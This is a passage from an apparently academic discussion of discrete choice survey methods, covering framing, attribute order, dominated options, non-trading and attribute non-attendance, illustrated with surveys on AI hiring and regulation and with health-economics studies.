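| Accuracy, upper end of the interval | 1.14 | 44% |

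The accuracy wording could therefore have reduced the share choosing system C by 12 percentage points or raised it by three. A reduction of 12 points would be nearly as large as the difference between medicine and hiring, one of the study's clearest results (odds ratio 0.53). The experiment makes a very large framing effect unlikely but leaves a moderate one possible. If the true odds ratio is 0.81, a study would need about five times as many people to have a good chance of detecting it.

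The design also limits what can be concluded from the result, because transparency always fell as accuracy rose, as it did in the citizens' juries. Someone who chose system C gave up all transparency for 20 percentage points of accuracy, but might have done the same for five points or for fifteen. The wording could therefore change how much that person cares about errors without changing the choice. A full choice experiment would vary accuracy and transparency independently and give each person several tasks. The researcher could then compare how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation under each wording. Hunsicker and colleagues collected one choice per person, 468 in all, compared with more than 15,000 in the hiring experiment.

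The result may also not hold for systems that make very few errors. Going from system A to system C raises accuracy by about a quarter but cuts errors by four-fifths, so people who think in proportions should find the error wording more persuasive. This gap grows as systems improve. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises accuracy by less than 1% but cuts errors by 90%.

### Judging one system and choosing between several

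Although the wording had no clear effect on choices, it changed what people thought of the system they had chosen. On a five-point scale, those who read the accuracy wording rated their system 0.17 points more competent and trusted it 0.18 points more. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the effect on competence was as large as the difference in competence ratings between people who had chosen the 85% system and people who had chosen the 75% system, with each group rating its own choice.

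A simple model shows how wording can affect ratings and leave choices alone. Let $x$ be a system's accuracy and let $f$ stand for the wording:

$$V_f(x) = c_f + b_f\,x$$

The term $c_f$ is the general impression that a wording creates, and $b_f$ is the weight of each percentage point. When people rate a single system, both terms matter. When they choose between two systems with the same wording, the general impression cancels out:

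$$V_f(x_1) - V_f(x_2) = b_f\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Wording that makes every system sound better by the same amount therefore raises trust without changing which system people choose. Choices change only if the wording alters $b_f$.

In studies of advice, wording also matters when people judge one system at a time. Hunsicker and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Kim and Song told some people that an AI was 80% accurate and others that it had a 20% error rate. Those told about its accuracy moved further towards its suggestions. Septiari and Goedono found the same pattern in 2019 with a decision aid described as either correct in 8 out of 10 cases or incorrect in 2 out of 10.

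People in Kim and Song's experiment accepted the AI's suggestions even more readily when they heard nothing about its accuracy. They may have assumed that it was right more than 80% of the time. When a survey leaves out the error rate, people may therefore assume one of their own. In the hiring experiment, applicants who opted out of the AI would be evaluated by a person, but Wang and colleagues point out that the survey never stated how accurate this evaluation was.

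The general impression also doesn't cancel out when people compare an AI system with something other than a similar AI system. The Danish survey by Ploug and colleagues let people reject all the AI systems on offer. Describing systems by their errors in such a survey could lead more people to reject them all, even if it didn't affect which system the others chose.

### Calling the system "AI", an "algorithm" or a "computer program"

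The name of the technology could have a similar effect. Markus Langer, Tim Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, reported in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022). The term used for a system changed how people perceived its properties, such as its complexity, and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

People who react differently to "computer program" and "AI" may be imagining different systems. "Computer program" may suggest fixed rules that someone wrote down, while "AI" may suggest a system that learned from data and that nobody fully understands.

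In a choice between two AI systems, any difference in general impression should again cancel out. But the 27.2-percentage-point effect of human involvement in the hiring experiment comes from comparing systems in which a human decides with systems in which "AI decides alone". Changing the second description to "a computer program decides alone" would shrink the effect if it sounded less worrying, or increase it if it sounded cruder. A researcher could test this by randomly giving half the applicants the other term.

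### Cancers found and cancers missed

Health economists have tested equivalent wordings in full choice experiments and found that wording affects trade-offs as well as impressions. For *Does Attribute Framing in Discrete Choice Experiments Influence Willingness to Pay*, Howard and Salkeld (2009) sent out 1,920 surveys about screening tests for colorectal cancer and got 1,157 back. Some surveys described how many cancers a test finds, and others how many it misses. The wording significantly changed how much people were willing to pay for a test that detects one more cancer, although the amount should be the same, since finding one more cancer means missing one fewer. It also changed how people balanced benefits against harms and, in some circumstances, the relative importance of the attributes.

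In the model above, this means the wording changed the weight $b_f$ relative to the weight on price. As in the Tayside study of cervical screening, a difference in scale can't explain this change. This makes it harder to treat the null result from the AI experiment as proof that wording doesn't affect choices.

*Survival or Mortality*, by Veldwijk and colleagues, tested a similar contrast in genetic screening for colorectal cancer. A representative sample of Dutch people aged 55 to 65 completed nine choice tasks with four attributes. One version of the tasks gave the probability of surviving the cancer, and the other gave the probability of dying from it. According to Soekhai's *Choice Modelling in Health* (2021), this study also found that framing affected the importance of attributes.

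### Good and bad wordings for the same treatment

Soekhai examined which attributes are sensitive to framing in an experiment with 192 Dutch patients with Graves' disease, which makes the thyroid overactive. Patients saw one treatment at a time and picked its best and worst feature, a method called best-worst scaling. One group read only positive wordings, such as a 90% chance of no severe side effects. Another read only negative ones, such as a 10% chance of severe side effects or a 30% chance of not being cured. A third group read the usual mixture, with the chance of a cure alongside the risks.

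In a model combining all three groups, the negative wording multiplied the weight of a cure by 2.6, while the positive wording cut the weight of severe side effects to about a tenth. Soekhai concludes that attributes matter more when described negatively, which fits the theory that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

These multipliers probably overstate what would happen in a choice between treatments. In best-worst scaling, the multiplier applies to both how good or bad a feature looks overall and the differences between its levels. A 10% chance of severe side effects no longer looks like a bad feature when it is described as a 90% chance of avoiding them, so much of the change may come from this overall impression. That part cancels out when both treatments are described with the same wording.

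Because each group has separate estimates, the groups can be compared using only the differences between levels. The table shows the effect of each attribute's full range divided by the effect of receiving medication instead of radioactive iodine, a contrast worded the same way in both groups. This division also removes differences in consistency between the groups.

| Attribute and range | All positive (76 patients) | All negative (63 patients) |
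|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cure, 40% to 100% | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| Risk of severe side effects, 0% to 10% | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| Risk of permanent voice changes, 0% to 10% | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Risk of calcium deficiency, 0% to 15% | 0.42 | 0.73 |

A cure had the same weight in both groups, while the three risks weighed 40% to 74% more when the survey described them as risks. But the groups were small, and the change for severe side effects is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The patients had also just completed 12 ordinary choice tasks with the usual mixture of wordings, which could have weakened any framing effect because they already knew both the positive and negative sides of some of the figures.

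With the usual mixture of wordings, the chance of a cure was the only attribute worded positively, so patients usually picked it as the best feature when it was high. They did so 88% of the time when the chance was 100% and 83% of the time when it was 85%. Their answers therefore barely showed whether they preferred a certain cure to a likely one. In the choice tasks, where they compared whole treatments, they clearly preferred the certain cure.

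If the pattern carried over to AI, respondents would give wrongful rejections more weight when a survey described them as errors than when it described the same systems by the share of qualified applicants they accept. The hiring survey presents an explanation and an appeal as benefits but the error rate as a harm, so its wording could also have made accuracy look more valuable relative to both. No experiment has yet measured the size of this effect with varying error rates and independent safeguards.

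### Numbers, pictures and background information

*Does changing the way a discrete choice experiment (DCE) is presented* (Yu, 2021) reviews experiments that gave separate groups of people different versions of a survey. The versions differed in their text, their use of formats other than text, the amount of information or the structure of the choice tasks. Using separate groups helps because someone who saw both versions might notice that they were equivalent and try to answer consistently.

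Yu also ran such an experiment with members of the public, who chose between ways of assessing nerve damage caused by chemotherapy. After testing whether preferences differed between the versions, Yu combined the data for the final models. Combining them would make little sense if preferences had differed greatly, so the presentation probably had at most a modest effect.

Risks are a particular problem because many people find percentages hard to interpret. *Using Eye-Tracking Methods to Investigate the Framing of Risk Attributes* describes a breast screening experiment in which one version gave the chance of detecting a cancer and the risk of unnecessary treatment as percentages, and the other added icons. Because both versions include the percentages, the experiment isolates the effect of adding icons but can't show what would happen if icons replaced the numbers.

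A picture could help people grasp the size of a risk, but it could also make the risk stand out from attributes that the survey describes only in words. Andersson and colleagues found that the focusing effect was stronger when people saw payments as graphs, which suggests that graphics can direct attention to large differences. A survey that used icons for wrongful rejections and plain text for explanations might therefore increase the apparent importance of accuracy. Hunsicker and colleagues avoided this kind of mismatch by giving both groups a percentage and a frequency, such as 85 correct predictions in 100 cases, so their experiment did not test whether the two formats would produce different choices.

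### The order of the attributes

An attribute's position in the list could also affect its weight, for example if people read the top rows more carefully. Wang, Rowen and Chen (2025), in *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment*, tested this with 2,463 people in the United Kingdom and Australia. Respondents chose between lives described by their length and 13 attributes from the EQ Health and Wellbeing questionnaire. Randomly assigned groups saw either health attributes, such as hearing and mobility, or wellbeing attributes, such as loneliness and control, at the top of the list.

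The paper reports that 4 of 78 coefficients differed significantly between the two orders, which is what we would expect from chance at the 5% level. The test statistics in its results actually pass the 5% threshold for seven coefficients, but chance alone would produce at least seven about one time in ten. The effects on the value of whole health states were larger but inconsistent, as the table shows. (As before, 1 is full health and 0 is being dead.)

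| Estimate | Health first | Wellbeing first |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the worst state, United Kingdom | −0.634 | −0.791 |
| Value of the worst state, Australia | −0.588 | −0.539 |
| Effect of being unable to get around, United Kingdom | −0.140 | −0.203 |
| Effect of being unable to get around, Australia | −0.134 | −0.203 |

Putting wellbeing first made the worst state look worse in the United Kingdom and slightly better in Australia, so there is no general rule for correcting other surveys. Mobility is the most convincing exception, because being unable to get around counted for more in both countries when it appeared further down the list, and both differences were significant. If people simply paid more attention to the top rows, it would have counted for less. Eyesight, another health attribute, showed no such increase.

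Earlier studies of health states also disagree about whether the order of attributes matters. Wang, Rowen and colleagues cite two that found no consistent effect and two that found an attribute's position could change its prominence. They recommend that researchers keep the order of the original questionnaire so that values from different studies remain comparable.

Surveys about AI usually have no established order of attributes to keep. A computer shuffled the rows for each task in the hiring experiment and for each respondent in the regulation experiment, so no attribute could benefit from always being at the top. Shuffling averages out the effects of order but does not show how large they are. The hiring results barely changed when Wang and colleagues controlled for position, but random shuffling should produce this result even if position matters. To see whether errors count for more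 in the top row than in the bottom row, a researcher would have to estimate their effect separately for each position.

### Labels that leave the content to respondents

The tests that describe results as accuracy or errors, or as survival or death, all compare two ways of giving the same information. Many labels in surveys about AI raise a different problem because they are vague about what is on offer. People who respond differently to a vague label and a specific one aren't necessarily being inconsistent, since they may be valuing different things.

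| Label | What respondents have to imagine |
|---|---|
| "Meaningful explanation" | What it covers, how detailed it is and whether they could act on it |
| "Independent bias audit" | Who carries it out, who sees the results and what happens if it finds bias |
| "People's safety against AI harms" | Which harms, how likely they are and how many the rules would prevent |
| "Technological innovation in AI" | Which products, who would benefit and how soon |

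In the hiring survey, systems offered either no explanation or a "meaningful" one, which implies that the explanation is worth having. One applicant might imagine a letter listing the reasons for the rejection, and another a general description of how the software works. The average effect of 12.8 percentage points applies to this mix of imagined explanations. An employer who sends a standard paragraph can't expect the same reaction, because many rejected applicants may not find it meaningful.

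The label for the bias audit did not imply success in the same way. Applicants learned only that an independent audit was "available", which could mean that an auditor had already tested the system or that someone could ask for a test. They weren't told whether the employer would have to fix any bias the auditor found. This may partly explain why the audit had the smallest effect in the survey, at 6.8 points. Wang and colleagues had predicted that an audit would matter less than an appeal because it gives an individual applicant nothing to use. That is plausible, but people who care a great deal about bias might also give little weight to an audit with no stated consequences. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that applicants care little about bias.

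More specific labels would help separate these explanations. Half of the applicants could see the original "meaningful explanation" and the other half "a letter giving the three main reasons for the decision". With as many applicants and tasks as in the original experiment, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about three percentage points, or a quarter of the original effect. For the audit, the specific version could require the employer to stop using the system and correct any bias before using it again. If the audit's effect rose sharply, the original label would have understated how much applicants value protection from bias.

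The labels in the regulation experiment are harder to replace because they describe broad political aims. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* takes several steps to make them comparable, including neutral wording of similar length. It aims for information equivalence, meaning that changing one feature of a proposal should not change what people believe about its other features. But the wording is still uneven, because the safety option mentions people who benefit and harms to avoid, while the innovation option mentions only the technology. "Better medicines and services through AI" would also mention a benefit to people, and might have narrowed the gap of 12 percentage points.

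Respondents also appear to have understood "AI harms" differently. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. They may have been imagining more serious harms, and would not necessarily give up more innovation than others to prevent the same harm. Someone who thinks of a fatal accident and someone who thinks of a misleading advertisement may choose differently even if they agree on how much a life is worth.

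People who chose safety did not necessarily oppose innovation. When people rated each proposal separately, even the less popular options averaged above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. To measure how much innovation people would give up for safety, a survey would have to offer specific consequences, such as rules that prevent a stated number of injuries a year but delay new medical AI by six months or two years. Respondents might doubt the figures, but they would all be considering the same trade-off.

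## Dominated options and respondents who do not trade

Researchers who doubt their data often look for two patterns. Some respondents choose a dominated option, which is no better than its rival on any attribute and worse on at least one. Others show a dominant preference, always picking the option that is best on one attribute, such as accuracy. Random utility theory predicts that some careful people will choose dominated options, and an unsuitable attribute range can make people who are willing to trade look as if they are not. Both patterns can still look irrational, and researchers sometimes exclude the people who show them.

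### How many careful people should fail a dominance test

A dominance test is a task in which one option is clearly better. If its utility is higher by $d$ and the scale is one, the logit formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-d})$ that a respondent chooses it. The rest fail the test:

$$P(\text{fail}) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

The table applies this to the invented insurer survey.

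| How the two systems differ | $d$ | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| No surcharge or 10 dollars | 0.5 | 38% |
| Human review or none | 1 | 27% |
| 10% or 30% errors | 2 | 12% |
| 10% errors with a review, or 30% without | 3 | 5% |
| Best or worst level of all three attributes | 4 | 2% |

A failure rate therefore means little unless the researcher knows how far apart the two options were. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 health studies published in 2015, of which 28 included a dominance test. In 46% of these 28 studies, researchers excluded people at least partly because of the test. Tervonen and colleagues obtained details of 14 tests and compared the number of failures in each with the number predicted from the study's own coefficients. Failures were significantly less common than predicted in seven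 tests, about as common in five and more common in two. Only one study had a failure rate above 10%, and neither option in its test was dominant.

This comparison works poorly for confusing surveys. Their coefficients will be small, so the formula will predict many failures and almost any result will look good. In one study the formula predicted that 49% would fail.

The standard formula also exaggerates the noise in such easy tasks. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, give the example of two routes that cost the same but take 10 and 11 minutes. A logit model predicts that drivers will split almost evenly, although hardly anyone has a reason to take the slower route. Part of the noise in a simple logit model comes from differences in taste, such as how much people mind a delay. Those differences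 don't matter when one option is at least as good on every attribute. People also make fewer mistakes when the choice is easy. Bliemer and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly that estimated the scale separately for each task and found it much larger, meaning less noise, in the task with a dominant option.

### Whether to delete the people who fail

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, recommend caution about deleting such responses. They argue that deletion may remove valid preferences, make the sample less representative and reduce statistical power, and that random utility models may be able to handle these responses.

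Researchers who delete everyone who fails a dominance test lose more valid responses when the test is noisier. Suppose 10% of respondents click at random, so half of them fail. If 12% of careful respondents also fail, as the formula predicts for $d = 2$, about two-thirds of the people deleted will have been careful. If only 2% of careful respondents fail, because the task is so easy, nearly three-quarters of those deleted will have clicked at random. If Bliemer and colleagues are right, dominance tests are therefore more useful than the simple formula suggests, though a single test still misses half of the random clickers.

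Deletion can also distort the results when everyone has understood the task. Suppose the difference between 10% and 30% errors is worth 3 units of utility to half of the respondents and 1 unit to the other half. If the options in the test differ only in their error rates, 5% of those who care more about errors will fail, compared with 27% of those who care less. Deleting everyone who fails raises the average weight of errors by about 7%, a bias that could easily go unnoticed. Ten of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues reviewed checked whether excluding people affected their models, and none found that it did.

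Some respondents fail rationality tests because they read more into the options than the researcher intended. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, asked respondents to think aloud while they chose between medical tests. Some whose answers looked irrational had assumed that a more expensive test would be better. Healthcare Economist's *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) quotes one who said that "if you pay more you are obviously going to get more", which gave this person a reason not to prefer the cheaper test. San Miguel, Ryan and Amaya-Amaya (2004), in *‘Irrational’ stated preferences*, likewise found that many people who failed their rationality tests had reformulated the task in their minds. Most respondents passed, but passing depended on the task's complexity and on people's demographic characteristics, so deleting those who failed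 could leave some groups underrepresented.

The same could happen in a survey about AI. If two hiring systems are identical except that one offers an appeal, an applicant might take the appeal as a sign that the employer expects mistakes and choose the other system. Asking people to explain their choices would reveal such reasoning, which the choices alone do not show.

### Dominated pairs in the hiring experiment

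Researchers who draw levels at random create dominated options without intending to. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, two attributes had three levels and four had two. Suppose every applicant ranks the levels of each attribute in the same order. With three levels there are nine equally likely combinations for systems A and B, and A is at least as good as B in six of them. With two levels, A is at least as good in three combinations out of four. The probability that A is at least as good on all six attributes is therefore

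$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 \approx 0.141$$

This includes the one pair in 144 in which the systems would be identical, which has to be subtracted. Doubling the result covers the cases in which B dominates A. Since the experiment excluded identical pairs, the last step is to divide by the share of pairs that remain:

$$\frac{2\,(0.1406 - 1/144)}{143/144} \approx 0.269$$

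About 27% of the pairs, or roughly two of the eight each applicant saw, should therefore contain a dominated system. The figure falls to 22% if applicants disagree about which of the two human roles is better, and to 13% if they disagree about the whole ranking of who decides.

These pairs can show whether applicants read the descriptions and rank the levels as the researcher assumes, but not how many extra errors an applicant would accept for a human decision, because choosing the better system means giving up nothing. Only the other 73% can show that. Bliemer and colleagues also warn that mixing dominated pairs with ordinary ones distorts the scale and can bias the coefficients. They recommend leaving dominated pairs out of the design or using a model that allows for more consistent answers when one option dominates.

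Some dominated pairs are still informative. In about 107 of the 15,352 pairs, the two systems should have differed only in whether a bias audit was available. The audit's average effect was 6.8 percentage points, so if average effects added up, 57% of applicants would have chosen the audited system in these pairs. If nearly all of them actually chose it, applicants would generally want an audit but rarely let it outweigh the other features. A share close to 57% would point to indifference, disagreement or careless answers. Other researchers could check this because Wang and colleagues have published their data.

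Surveys with fewer attributes contain more pairs without a trade-off. In the regulation experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the researcher can't say which proposals are dominated, because people disagree about who should write the rules and whether they should be national. But for someone who has a favourite level of each attribute, one proposal is at least as good as the other on every attribute in 68% of pairs, given three two-level attributes and no identical pairs. On average, only about three of each person's nine choices required giving up one preferred feature for another. The experiment is therefore better suited to showing which features people prefer than how strongly they prefer them.

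### Respondents who always follow one attribute

A dominant preference may only mean that no option in the survey was good enough to change the respondent's mind. Suppose an applicant would accept up to 15 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants to have a human decide. The table shows how this applicant, making no mistakes, would answer surveys that vary only the error rate and who decides.

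| Error rates in the survey | Choice when the human system makes more errors | Apparent behaviour | What the choices reveal about the value of a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | Always the human | Always follows the human role | More than 10 points |
| 10% and 30% | Always the lower error rate | Always follows accuracy | Less than 20 points |
| 10%, 20% and 30% | The human if the gap is 10 points, the lower error rate if it is 20 | Trades | Between 10 and 20 points |

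The same applicant appears to care only about the human role, only about accuracy or about both, depending on the gap between the error rates. A wide gap can produce a dominant preference for accuracy that a narrow gap can hide. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) explain in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data* that someone who always follows one attribute provides only an upper or a lower limit on the trade-off rate.

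A narrow range can also hide a real refusal to trade. Another applicant might trade freely between error rates of 10% and 30% but reject any system that wrongly turns away more than half of qualified applicants, whatever safeguards it offers. A survey whose highest error rate is 30% can't detect that limit.

Noise alone also produces many apparent non-traders. Rouwendal and Blaeij show in *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis* that an ordinary logit model, in which everyone is willing to trade, is compatible with such patterns. In the invented insurer survey, respondents choose the more accurate system in 75% of the pairs where error rates differ. Error rates are equal in a third of all pairs, where either choice is consistent with always following accuracy, so about 83% of choices overall are consistent with that rule. Over eight tasks, 23% of respondents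 would never choose the less accurate system, even though all have the same preferences and would give up some accuracy for a review or a lower price. With 12 tasks, the share would be 11%. A short survey therefore overstates how many people refuse to trade.

Many women in the maternity survey by Ratcliffe and Longworth did not trade one attribute against another. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, looked for the causes of this behaviour in three Norwegian surveys of travellers. In each block of six or nine choices, between 21% and 41% of respondents always chose the option that was best on one attribute, usually price or travel time. For most attributes, the best and worst levels were 25% above and below the values for the respondent's own journey. A 20-minute trip therefore varied only from 15 to 25 minutes, which may be too little to offset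 a strong dislike of higher fares.

In the survey of car commuters, 77% of the one-attribute answers came from people who had called the difference between the best and worst level of that attribute "very important", compared with 42% among people who traded. People with higher incomes were also more likely to choose the fastest trip every time. Killi and colleagues conclude that the main explanation is strong preferences combined with narrow ranges on the other attributes. The think-aloud study by Ryan and colleagues supports this, since the people who seemed unwilling to trade said they valued one attribute very highly and were not trying to simplify the task.

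The travel evidence is not decisive, because someone who simplifies the task would also tend to pick the attribute that matters most to them. One block used a narrower range, of 10% above and below the usual values, because people in a pilot had almost always put time and price ahead of traffic information. The share who always chose the faster trip was 17% in that block, compared with 22% and 19% in the two earlier ones. The lower share fits the range explanation, but the third attribute also changed, and Killi and colleagues did not assign the ranges at random.

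Hess and colleagues point out that the right way to treat non-traders depends on why they do not trade. If people always choose the same kind of option because they have a strong preference, their answers belong in the analysis. If they are bored or confused, their answers do not reveal how much they would trade. Others answer strategically, like opponents of road tolls who reject every toll road hoping to influence policy. An applicant who objects to AI in hiring on principle might likewise choose the human whatever the error rates.

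The choices alone usually can't separate these reasons, but a follow-up question could help. Applicants who always chose a human decision could see one more pair, in which the human system wrongly rejects 60% of qualified applicants and the AI system 10%. Those who switch are willing to trade, while those who still choose the human may need an even larger difference in error rates to switch, object on principle or have ignored the error rates.

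### Choosing the first proposal

Some respondents favour an option because of where it appears. In the regulation experiment, people chose Proposal 1 in 55.8% of pairs and Proposal 2 in 44.2%. This gap of 11.6 percentage points is about as large as the effect of safety over innovation.

Position still doesn't bias that effect, because safety proposals appeared first as often as second. Safety and innovation proposals both gained about 5.8 points when they came first and lost about 5.8 when they came second. These gains and losses cancel in the average over 128,151 pairs, but they may not cancel for one person with nine pairs, so estimates of individual preferences are more vulnerable to position bias.

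Balancing does not recover the information lost to careless choices. If people picked the first proposal without reading in 11.6% of pairs and ignored position in the rest, they would choose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, as observed. The unread choices would pull the shares for safety and innovation towards 50%, so an effect of 13.6 points among the other choices would shrink to 12 overall. If people instead read both proposals and favoured the first only when they found the two about equally good, the effect would shrink less.

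A dominance test also cannot detect people who always pick the first option if the better option comes first. Deleting everyone who always chooses the same side does not reliably fix this. In the hiring experiment, 23 of the 1,919 applicants chose the same side in all eight tasks, but about 15 would have done so by chance even if everyone had read carefully, because the better system was equally likely to be on either side. When Wang and colleagues left out all 23, no effect changed by more than 0.1 percentage points.

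## Evidence that respondents ignore attributes

Economists use the term "attribute non-attendance" for making choices without using one or more of the attributes shown. For example, an applicant who always chooses the hiring system with a human decision-maker may never have read the error rates. If someone ignores error rates, the range and wording of those rates don't affect their choices, and their coefficient on errors is zero.

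Respondents who ignore an attribute can distort a trade-off rate even when everyone else answers carefully. Suppose a human decision adds 0.50 to every applicant's utility. Half of the applicants ignore the error rate, and for the other half each percentage point of wrongful rejections subtracts 0.05. The average loss per percentage point is then 0.025, so the averaged coefficients suggest that applicants would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants to have a human decide, although those who used the error rate would accept only 10. A single logit model fitted to everyone's choices would also give a figure close to 20.

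In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, applicants valued a human decision as much as a reduction of roughly 19 percentage points in the error rate. If half of the applicants had ignored the error rates, the figure for the other half would be about 10 points.

### Asking respondents what they ignored

Researchers can ask people which attributes they ignored, or infer this from their choices or eye movements. Asking is the cheapest method. Watson, Porteous and colleagues (2019), in *Mode and Frame Matter*, gave four British samples the same survey about pharmacies, which had eight attributes. Of the people who answered by post, 51% said they had considered every attribute, compared with 64% in face-to-face interviews and about 74% in two internet panels. Between 3% and 10% said they had ignored cost.

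The samples differed in age, education and health, so the way people took the survey may not explain the gap. The internet panels reported the most attention even though they finished in about 16 minutes, while the postal sample took 21. These reports also depend on memory and honesty, and some people may say they ignored an attribute when they gave it little weight.

### A model that sets ignored attributes to zero

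Researchers often use a latent class model to infer non-attendance from choices. For this purpose, the model assumes that respondents belong to unobserved groups, or classes, that each ignore a different combination of attributes. With three attributes there are eight combinations, from using all of them to using none, and with six there are 64.

The researcher fixes the coefficient of every ignored attribute at zero and keeps the other coefficients the same in all classes. Let $a_{ck}$ be 1 if class $c$ uses attribute $k$ and 0 if it ignores it. The utility of an option with levels $x_k$ is then

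$$V_c = \sum_k a_{ck}\,\beta_k\,x_k$$

The next step is to calculate how likely a respondent's whole series of choices would be in each class. Weighting these probabilities by the class sizes $\pi_c$ gives the overall probability of the series:

$$P_n = \sum_c \pi_c \prod_t P(\text{choice in task } t \mid c)$$

Software then searches for the coefficients and class sizes that make everyone's actual choices most likely.

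Researchers can use the same probabilities to estimate which class a person belongs to. Suppose half of the applicants ignore error rates, and the rest choose the more accurate of two otherwise identical systems 73% of the time. An applicant who chooses the more accurate system in six of eight such pairs has a 74% probability of being in the class that uses error rates. For an applicant who does so in four, the probability is 28%.

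A model with 64 classes has 63 class sizes to estimate, which is too many for most surveys. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, reduced the number to six by assuming that someone who ignores one attribute is no more likely to ignore another. This assumption is doubtful, since a bored respondent will probably ignore several attributes. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, added classes in stages, starting with those whose members ignored at most one attribute, and dropped any class with less than 5% of respondents.

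### Weak preferences that look like no attention

The model's main flaw is that it doesn't allow for people who care only a little about an attribute. It gives each person either a coefficient of zero for that attribute or the same coefficient as everyone else who uses it. A weak preference is often closer to zero, so the model can count people who have one as ignoring the attribute. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, a 2013 paper by Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues, addresses this problem.

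The model can greatly overestimate how many respondents ignore an attribute. Suppose nobody ignores the error rate, but a cut in it is worth 1 unit of utility to half of the applicants and 0.2 units to the rest. If each applicant chooses between eight pairs of systems that differ only by that cut, the model will estimate that roughly 30% of applicants ignored the error rate.

Arora and colleagues tried to distinguish people who ignore an attribute from those who care about it only a little. They asked 404 Ethiopian health workers to make seven choices between two jobs or staying in their current one. Their first model was the one described above. In the second, the strength of each preference could also vary continuously between people, so someone who cared a little about training no longer had to count as ignoring it. For the 202 health extension workers, who provide care in their communities,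 the table shows the estimated share who ignored each attribute.

| Attribute | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 100% | 0% |
| Workload | 83% | 68% |
| Chance to improve health in the community | 72% | 0% |
| Quality of the facility | 70% | 0% |
| Training | 48% | 0% |
| Management | 22% | 0% |

Only workload still shows any non-attendance, and that estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 94%.

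The second model also fitted the choices much better. A model that let preferences vary but included no non-attendance fitted better than the first model. For the other 202 workers (midwives and similar staff, and administrators), this model also beat the second on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Most of the apparent non-attendance in Ethiopia was therefore probably weak preference.

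Even the second model assumes a shape for how preferences vary, which for most attributes in Arora and colleagues' study was a bell curve. If many people barely care about workload and a few care a great deal, a bell curve fits badly, and the model may again count those who barely care as ignoring it.

The estimated rates of ignoring attributes fell less in a Chinese survey about COVID-19 vaccines. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked 1,576 adults to choose between neither vaccine and two that differed in effectiveness, length of protection, side effects and price. A simple model that did not allow for groups with different preferences estimated that only 9% of people used all four attributes and 73% ignored the price. Allowing for such groups changed the estimates to 29% and 64%, although the paper's reported sizes for the classes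 that ignored price add up to only 44%. Each person completed only four choice tasks, which provide little evidence about what that person ignored.

The choice of model had a dramatic effect on willingness to pay:

| Model | Willingness to pay for 95% rather than 65% effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Varied preferences, everyone uses every attribute | 327 dollars |
| Non-attendance, one set of preferences | 70 dollars |
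| Non-attendance and preference groups, largest group (80% of people) | 107 dollars |
| Non-attendance and preference groups, second group (13%) | 657 dollars |

The fall from 327 to 70 dollars shows the same distortion in real data as in the invented example. When the model allowed for people ignoring the price, the price coefficient for those who used it became about seven times as large. But the 70 dollars applies only to people who used the price. It doesn't measure what the other 73% would pay, so it can't replace the 327 dollars as an average for the public.

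### What people say, choose and look at

Health economists at the University of Aberdeen have studied whether British respondents, most of whom rarely pay for health care directly, take its cost seriously. In Genie, Ryan and Krucien, *To pay or not to pay?*, 517 people with chronic pain chose between support programmes costing 5 to 20 pounds. Afterwards, 10% said they had never considered the cost, but their choices suggested a much higher figure. When the researchers sorted people into six classes without fixing any coefficients at zero, cost had no significant effect in two classes that together made up 55% of the sample.

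The 55% is probably too high. People in both classes strongly preferred to buy nothing, and someone who turns down every programme reveals little about how price affects them. Cost was also the second most important attribute in the whole sample, with a relative importance of 23%.

In a later experiment, Genie, Ryan and Krucien (2023) tracked people's eyes as they chose between appointments with a family doctor. Of the 104 participants, 51 were shown a cost. They failed to look at it in only 8% of tasks, and two people accounted for nearly half of these cases. They also spent 22% longer looking at the other attributes than participants who were not shown a cost. The study took place in a laboratory on a university campus, where participants may have read more carefully than people who answer surveys at home.

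| Survey | Evidence | Cost ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies (Watson and colleagues) | What people said | 3% to 10% of people |
| Pain programmes (Genie and colleagues) | What people said | 10% of people |
| Pain programmes (Genie and colleagues) | Choices | 55% of people |
| Vaccines (Xiao and colleagues) | Choices | 64% or 73% of people |
| Doctor's appointments (Genie and Ryan) | Eye movements | 8% of tasks |

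Only the two figures for pain programmes come from the same people, but the gap between them is too large to dismiss. It arises partly because the methods measure different things. Someone who reads a price of 10 pounds and decides it doesn't matter has looked at the cost and may say they considered it, but still makes the same choices as someone who never saw it.

The attributes people say they ignore don't always match where they look. Genie and Ryan found only a weak association between the two. Their review describes one study of food choices that also found a mismatch and another that found a stronger link. In the breast screening experiment that added icons to percentages, eye movements confirmed what people said about ignoring risks.

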